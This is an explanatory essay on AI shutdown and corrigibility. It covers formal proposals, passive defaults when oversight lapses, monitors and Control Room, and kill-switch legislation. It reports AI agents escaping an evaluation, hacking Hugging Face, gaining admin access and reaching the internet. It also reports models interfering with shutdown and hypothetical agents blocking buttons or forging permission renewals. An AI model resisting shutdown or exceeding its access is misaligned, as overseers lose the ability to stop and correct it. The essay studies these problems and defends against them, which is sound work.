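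Much of the trouble comes from agents that can rank every pair of outcomes. Such an agent may be exactly indifferent to whether a button is pressed, but a small bonus for either outcome makes it prefer that outcome. People often can't rank their options so completely. Someone who cannot decide between two careers may still be undecided after one employer offers an extra £100 a year.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, an idea he developed further in 2025. Such an agent prefers better results to worse ones when comparing runs that end at noon, or runs that end in the evening, but has no preference between a run that ends at noon and one that ends in the evening. Suppose it would complete 4 units of work by noon and 10 by evening, with equal chances of a shutdown at each time. Blocking the shutdown button guarantees that it runs until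 evening but reduces the work it completes by 1 unit.

| | Shutdown at noon | Shutdown in the evening | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Block the button | 3, if noon still came | 9 | 9 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button because 9 is more than 7. Thornley's agent compares 4 with 3 and 10 with 9, and leaves the button alone. He shows that, under further conditions, such an agent ignores the effect of its actions on how long it will run.

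Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds, using a reward that shrank when an agent kept choosing the same run length. The agents learned to vary the length while still collecting rewards effectively within each run. It is an open question whether this carries over to a large model with a long task.

Rubi Hudson's proposal, also from 2025, resembles compensation. The agent first learns to predict how much reward each action would bring if it could refuse an update to its goals without penalty. It then receives the predicted amount when it accepts the update, so it gains nothing by refusing. Hudson proves that the method can turn a suitable goal into a corrigible one without loss of performance, and tests it in two grid worlds.

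In the same year, Aran Nayebi suggested putting an agent's objectives in a strict order: deference to humans, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact, and finally the task. The objectives are weighted so that success at a lower one can never make up for a breach of a higher one. For example, if the task can earn at most 1 point, the smallest act of disobedience might lose 10. Nayebi proved that such an agent is corrigible in the partially observable off-switch game.

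When a system has learned these objectives only approximately, the guarantee only limits the probability of a violation. Nayebi also proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will stay corrigible after an attacker modifies it. His design is still the closest of these to a response to lost oversight, since an agent that values a usable off switch would presumably try to restore a broken one.

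| Work | What it establishes | What the agent does when nobody can reach the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | An uncertain machine gains by deferring to an informed human | Continues if it expects a good result |
| Partially observable version | The machine should sometimes bypass a human who knows less | Continues if it expects a good result |
| Safe interruptibility | Some learners do not learn to avoid interruptions | Continues |
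| Compensation for shutdown | Removes the motive to press or block the button | Continues, with no reason to repair the button |
| Preferences only between runs of equal length | Removes the motive to pay for a longer run | Continues |
| Objectives in strict order | The agent defers and keeps the switch usable, within the model | Depends on how the designer defines a usable switch |

### Letting silence press the button

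Most of these agents continue because their designers treat shutdown as something a person has to do. A designer can instead make the expiry of a timer count as a press of the shutdown button. The same results then help with lost oversight. An ordinary agent might forge a renewal of its permission for the same reason it would block the button. An agent with Thornley's preferences would not, because the forgery would take some work however long the agent ran and would gain it nothing it wants.

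A minor drawback is that this agent would make no effort to ask for an extension. It could let the timer run out on a half-finished report even though its user was in the next room. The designer would have to make asking for an extension part of the task.

OpenAI's shutdown timer works in this direction, although a sentence in a training document does not give a model the preferences in Thornley's proof. Nobody knows whether language models have the stable preferences these theorems assume. The theorems still help identify missing instructions. An instruction to accept any shutdown does not imply that the model should stop when nobody can shut it down, so a developer who wants both behaviors has to train for both.

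### Abandoning a task midway

Stopping can cause harm. Suppose an agent has paid 250 of 400 salaries when it loses its link to the finance department. If it stops, 150 people go unpaid. If the link has an ordinary fault, it would be better to finish. But if a thief has broken in and changed the account numbers, each further payment goes to the thief. The right response depends on why the link failed, which the agent may not be able to determine.

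The best reply is that an agent can crash at any time, so a task that cannot survive a stop was badly planned. In 2025, OpenAI asked its models to prepare for an abrupt shutdown before taking irreversible steps by backing up the current state, trying a dry run, and recording what they have done and how to reverse it. The payroll agent could prepare all 400 payments first and submit them as one batch, which leaves much less time in which a stop could result in only some staff being paid.

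These precautions were part of a root-level rule on side effects, which users could not override. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the rule to the user level, so users can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that users could already achieve much the same result.

Preparation can't make every task safe to interrupt. An agent talking a caller through first aid, for example, can't save the patient's condition and restore it later. A physical machine can hand over to a backup controller, and an agent could similarly follow a list of closing steps agreed before the task began. The list has to be short and fixed, because an agent allowed to take whatever steps seem necessary for a safe ending can always find another one, and its overseers can't check whether it was necessary.

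Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* mentions supplementary guidelines on matters such as tool integrations, which would be a natural place for such lists. A payroll tool and an emergency line need different lists. Yuval Shany, a legal scholar, finds the constitution's section on these guidelines "very brief and abstract" (Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

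For some jobs it isn't clear what being passive means. The developer of a model that checks other agents' commands has to choose in advance between fail-open and fail-closed, as with a filter that might crash.

### False reports that the overseers are compromised

If a model withdraws its help when it sees evidence of compromise, an attacker can try to fake that evidence. The attacker might use a web page or email to claim that criminals have taken over the company and that the model must stop work at once. Real takeovers are presumably rare, so most of these warnings would probably be false, as would most alarms for any rare loss of oversight.

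Anthropic's demand for strong evidence therefore matters. Under the constitution, Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency. OpenAI's 2025 rules give no authority to instructions in web pages, quoted text or tool outputs. This helps less against planted false information than against planted instructions, because an agent can refuse to obey a web page and still believe its report of a break-in.

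In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells an agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. The instructions include switching off two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrative access, so the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm. This is a good response to a suspicious page because the user is there to answer. If the user's account might be compromised, the agent needs confirmation through another channel.

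A more basic reply is that passivity limits what an attacker gains by convincing a model that its overseers are compromised. The attacker gets an interruption, which may be expensive, but does not get the model's help. If a model were instructed to resist compromised overseers, the same lie could turn it against its rightful ones. Anthropic prohibits sabotage and escape even when the chain of authority really has failed, which removes most of what an attacker could gain this way.

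The opposite deception is harder to deal with, because a competent thief will hide the theft from the model. Someone who runs stolen weights controls everything the model sees, and can also retrain it until the default is gone. The passive rule probably works best against an intruder or employee who can instruct the model but can't retrain it, and who leaves traces the model can recognise.

The clause on misconduct by Anthropic itself requires even more judgement, because in that case every channel and password is genuine. The clause could stop a model from serving corrupt leaders, but it also lets a user argue that an ordinary business decision is extreme misconduct. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a narrower role, in which models follow the chain of command and do not pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, even when some people disagree with the result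 in a particular case. This reduces false triggers, but a model that rarely questions its chain of command will also be slower to notice when the wrong people control it.

### From the document to the behaviour

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised rules. The 2025 version contained the same admission. Shany points out that Anthropic's constitution gives little context on how the company incorporates it into training. An outsider can read what Claude should do if someone steals its weights, but can't tell from the document whether any training examples covered that case, or how many did.

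Examples matter because a general principle leaves so much open. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have obvious answers, and so don't teach the model what to do when a decision is difficult. A sudden loss of oversight is likely to be difficult, because the model has a half-finished task, ambiguous evidence and nobody to ask. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A model that can't reach its overseers has to infer what that faithfulness requires.

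Tests by Palisade Research and others have found that current models usually accept shutdown, but some have interfered with it, occasionally even when explicitly told to allow it. Accepting a shutdown order is also easier than following a passive default, because a model that receives an order doesn't have to work out for itself when to stop.

Such results are harder to interpret when models can recognise tests. OpenAI tries to counter this by instructing its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. According to 日本時事新聞, the stated reason is that people can measure safety properly if models behave consistently in training, tests and real use. Tests become more informative if models follow this rule, but models may also recognise a test of whether they follow it, which makes that test's results hard to interpret too.

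Staying passive also requires repeated correct decisions. A process that has ended makes no further choices, but a passive model that is still running keeps receiving emails, error messages and requests from other agents, any of which might prompt it to resume work. Suppose it handles each one correctly with probability 99.9%. The chance that it stays passive through 200 messages is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. If it also recognises only nine in ten real losses of oversight, the chance that the default works falls to about 74%. The reliability of a password that expires at midnight doesn't depend on how many messages arrive.

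## Stop mechanisms outside the model and the laws that require them

A password that expires at midnight stops an agent whether or not the agent has learned to stop, because other software checks the password. Engineers likewise put an emergency stop outside the machine it stops, because a faulty component may be unable to carry out a stop command. A learned system may also act to avoid one.

Refineries and chemical plants have long had stop mechanisms separate from their ordinary controls. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), November 2026) gives the example of the safety systems that halt these plants in hazardous conditions. These systems usually have their own sensors, logic and valves, so a fault in the ordinary controls does not disable them.

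A language model is in one way easier to stop than a refinery. Each time it produces a word or chooses an action, a server has to run its network again, which is called inference. If the software in front of the servers blocks these runs, the model produces nothing, regardless of what it learned about shutdown in training.

This works only if the model cannot access that software. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they also gained full administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's own research network. If the stop program had run on that cluster, the agents could have switched it off. A stop mechanism therefore needs its own machines and accounts as well as its own code.

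### Who holds which switch

Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which someone can halt an AI system, from the physical infrastructure to the software and communications that let it act. Each level has "intervention owners", people with the technical means to carry out a shutdown, who may not work for the model's developer. They can usually act narrowly or broadly, for instance by disconnecting one chip or an entire data centre.

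For a commercial model that runs in a rented data centre, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Usual owner | Narrow stop | Broad stop, and what else it halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's tools and accounts | The company using the agent | Revoke one password | Revoke every agent's access, which halts the company's other automated work |
| Access to the model | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Block one customer | Withdraw the model from all customers |
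| Network | The data centre or its internet provider | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses, including those of unrelated services |
| Chips and servers | The data centre | Disconnect one chip | Switch off the building, with all its other customers' work |
| Electricity | The grid company | Cut off one site | Cut off a district, including its homes and hospitals |

Other measures limit AI activity without stopping it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes limits on the connections between chips in its list of controls for data centres. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slower connections would slow the training without affecting most small jobs.

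The right level for a stop depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the criminal's network address or access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops at once, which their owners have to coordinate. Whoever orders a stop has to identify the source of the incident and the least disruptive measure that would end it, and find out who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to verify that the stop worked.

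Finding an AI system's owner may take too long in an emergency. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI's case for mandatory switches, argues that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them. An agreed contact list would shorten the search, but the caller would still have to convince the owner.

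### The failed stop of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. In this case one company owned the model, the monitor and the switch. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the sequence from OpenAI's incident report:

| Time since the agent first got outside its limits | Event |
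|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges it |
| Not at all | The training run stops automatically, as OpenAI had expected |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff end the run by hand |

Detection took about 7% of that time, so a faster monitor would hardly have helped. The delay came afterwards, when the automatic stop did not trigger and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the system themselves. A test that introduced a breach deliberately and let it run until something stopped it could have exposed the fault beforehand.

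OpenAI then halted all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the company's second such pause in less than three months. The first, after the Hugging Face attack, lasted two weeks. The second lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to 金融界's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). A working automatic stop might not have prevented the second pause, because OpenAI also had to close the gap that had let the agent out and test the repair.

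### Thirty minutes to disprove an alarm

OpenAI had tightened its procedures after the July attack. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning had not covered the evaluations in which the attack began. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Some staff had noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not grasp how significant this was.

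The company therefore promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also set a rule that after one of the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Without such a rule, a responder who is unsure may keep investigating while the agent keeps working.

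If the rule applied to the September alert, the run should have ended about 42 minutes after the agent first got out, two hours earlier than it did. It is unclear whether OpenAI classed the alert as severe enough for the rule to apply.

The rule also relies on someone answering the alert, so if the responder is asleep, the 30 minutes pass and the activity continues. A software timer that paused the run unless somebody cancelled it would cover this case. OpenAI says it aims to go further, with graded responses and fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that the company told two members of Congress about this work on 2 September, 18 days before the automatic stop failed.

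Automatic pauses lose more research time because most alarms are false. Suppose a company gets 100 severe alerts a year, of which five are real. Staff clear 76 of the 95 false alerts within half an hour, taking 15 minutes on average, and need two and a half hours for each of the other 19. When an alert is real, they take the full half hour before pausing.

| Rule | Research time lost to false alarms | Time that real incidents continue after the alert |
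|---|---|---|
| Pause after 30 minutes without an all-clear | 38 hours a year | 2.5 hours a year |
| Pause at once and resume after an all-clear | 66.5 hours a year | Almost none |

The immediate pause loses another 28.5 hours of research and prevents 2.5 hours of uncontrolled activity. It is worthwhile if an hour of uncontrolled activity is more than about 11 times as harmful as an hour of lost research. That seems a safe assumption for agents that are breaking into other companies' computers.

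In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for long tasks, already used in some of its products, that suspends the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Suspending the session does not undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts. The guide also warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and it advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

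### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central switch for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a stop works as follows:

1. A monitoring model examines a job's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or has the job paused.
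2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for inference, the inference engine checks whether it still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system stores permissions temporarily instead of looking them up each time. OpenAI wants to make the stop instant. But the delay starts only when a person or system decides to stop the job. In September, most of the time passed before that decision or because the automatic stop failed.

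OpenAI has since made jobs stop automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. OpenAI had also expected an automatic stop in September, so results from realistic tests would be more reassuring than this description.

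Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or if somebody disables or tampers with it, the inference engine refuses all requests that Control Room covers until the service returns. An agent that attacked Control Room would therefore stop itself. This protects only against the loss of Control Room, which is one part of oversight. If the monitor misses a problem, or the person on duty ignores an alert, Control Room keeps working and the job still has permission to run.

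The switch covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. It does not cover customer services, for which OpenAI says it already has ways to take a model offline. Failing closed is less disruptive in research. If Control Room were down for 0.1% of the year, researchers would lose nearly nine hours of work. Under the same rule in a customer service, everyone who relies on the model would lose access for those hours.

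### Two duties

Legislators can require that a system be able to stop when an authorised person orders it to, or that it stop when people can no longer oversee it. OpenAI met the first requirement in September, though slowly, because its staff ended the run. A law that required the ability to stop but set no time limit would not have required OpenAI to do better.

Some specialised rules already impose the second duty or something close to it. German law requires a driverless car to seek a safe stop when its link to the supervisor breaks, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons limits how long and where a weapon may keep attacking. Proposed expiring licences for chips would have a similar effect on data centres. General AI laws and bills concentrate on the first duty.

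The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed text. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording accounts for the fact that an abrupt halt may be dangerous, but a person must still trigger the stop.

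Article 15 comes closer to the second duty. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", but they may also choose another way, and the article does not specify what a system should do when human oversight is lost.

Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it. An organisation that knowingly ran one with nobody overseeing it would presumably break this rule. Because the duty falls on the organisation, it helps only if somebody there notices that oversight has been lost.

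None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

Since 2 August 2026, Constantin reports, Article 93 has let the European Commission require providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, so the procedure is better suited to problems that develop over weeks than to those that need a response within minutes. The article probably would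 not have covered the September incident either, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. It would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The bill was in committee in mid-September, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, and there is no sign that it has moved since.

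Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. Stan reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill when Kennedy introduced it in September. Accounts of both bills describe buttons and orders, but no duty to stop when oversight fails.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September 2026. According to Stan, it directs state officials to promote a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it still works. Regular checks are a valuable addition because an automatic stop failed when OpenAI needed it. But an executive order directs the state's own officials, so companies probably won't have to install a switch until a law or contract requires it.

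The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). The headline quotes the argument that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. That is a reason to doubt that a British switch would be enough, but a weaker reason not to have one for the data centres and AI companies in Britain.

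| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Able to stop on order | Must stop when oversight is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, by the person overseeing the system | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies from the same dates | No | No; mentions fail-safe plans as an option |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Applies since August 2026 | Yes, through restriction, withdrawal or recall | No |
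| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, last reported in committee | Yes, including by government order | Not in the reported provisions |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Bill, blocked in September 2026 | Yes, by the company | Not in the reported provisions |
| California executive order | Signed in September 2026 | Directs officials to advance a switch | Not in the reported provisions |
| United Kingdom | Government rejected a kill switch in September 2026 | No | No |

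Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that hardware could fulfil the second duty if each data-centre chip needed a message from the authorities every minute and stopped working without it. If one message in a million were lost, independently of the others, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 144 false stops a day, and a single stopped chip can interrupt a training job that runs on thousands. Designers would have to let a chip miss several messages before it stopped, as they do with other heartbeats, which would also delay intended stops.

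### Data centres and copies

Critics of kill switches argue that a large model has no single place to switch off. Companies run such models in data centres around the world and deliberately avoid single points of failure. A developer may not control all the data centres, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stan. Precautions against breakdowns can also make a model harder to stop, because if an operator cuts the power to one of ten data centres, software may move its work to the other nine.

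A stop that withdraws permission avoids this problem, because every data centre can check the same list before it runs a job. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a global shutdown would be almost impossible but a local one is "probably technically trivial". He thinks local stops could have been enough for the incidents so far. The September run supports his technical point, since staff were able to end it once they acted.

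Copies outside the developer's control are harder to stop. Someone running stolen weights will not check the developer's list, and neither will anyone running a model that its maker has published for download. That leaves data centres, network operators and electricity companies to shut the copy down, and they may not know what their customers are running. If the copy is in another country, that country's government also has to cooperate.

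A partial stop may achieve little against a system that copies itself. If a stop shuts down 99% of 10,000 copies and the remaining 100 double in number every day, there would be 10,000 again in less than a week. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment from neutralising the threat, and warns that an adversarial system could leave dormant copies on other devices and return when the authorities relax their measures. Axios notes that it is still unknown whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

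A stop switch can be useful even if it doesn't work in every case. Most present incidents begin on computers that the developer controls, and an early stop there can prevent copies of the model from spreading. The argument for a fast local stop is therefore stronger if a global one is unlikely to work.

### The power to order a stop

Whoever can stop an AI system also has power over the people who depend on it. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro (2024) objected to proposals for building controls into chips. Castro warned that the controls could make American chips more expensive and less competitive, and that users in the US and abroad would fear that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computers. That fear is easier to understand after the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users.

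Kennedy's bill would leave the switch with the companies rather than give it to the government. Vermeer points out that a company has little incentive to use a switch, because a shutdown costs it money and may help its competitors. OpenAI did halt its own research twice in 2026, but both times after its agents had got out. ControlAI wants governments to have switches as well, partly so that a regulator with evidence of an emergency could stop several companies at once.

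In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. A law could answer some of this by requiring the government to name the system and the danger, choose the narrowest stop that would work, and let the order lapse after a few days unless a court extends it. An emergency order could then take effect quickly without lasting indefinitely. These limits would not satisfy users in other countries, who have no say in how an American court decides.

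A law that requires a system to stop when oversight is lost gives officials less discretion over when to stop it, because the law sets the trigger in advance. Some discretion remains, because whoever sends the signal that keeps the system running can also withhold it.

The remaining objection to stopping a model is the disruption it causes, and the usual reply is to stop as little as possible. To do that, a company needs switches ready that stop only part of the model's use. If it can withdraw a model only from everyone at once, even a justified stop will interrupt hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the incident. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies need to decide beforehand how they will isolate a system or safely reduce what it does, and that a kill switch has no chance of working without such policies.

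Operators also need a plan for restarting a stopped system. In an outage OpenAI describes, a protective circuit breaker had paused part of the system that allocates computers to models. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the circuit breaker released, all the changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service, and engineers had to reassign computers by hand. An operator should first discard or recheck any queued commands, then bring the machines back a few at a time.
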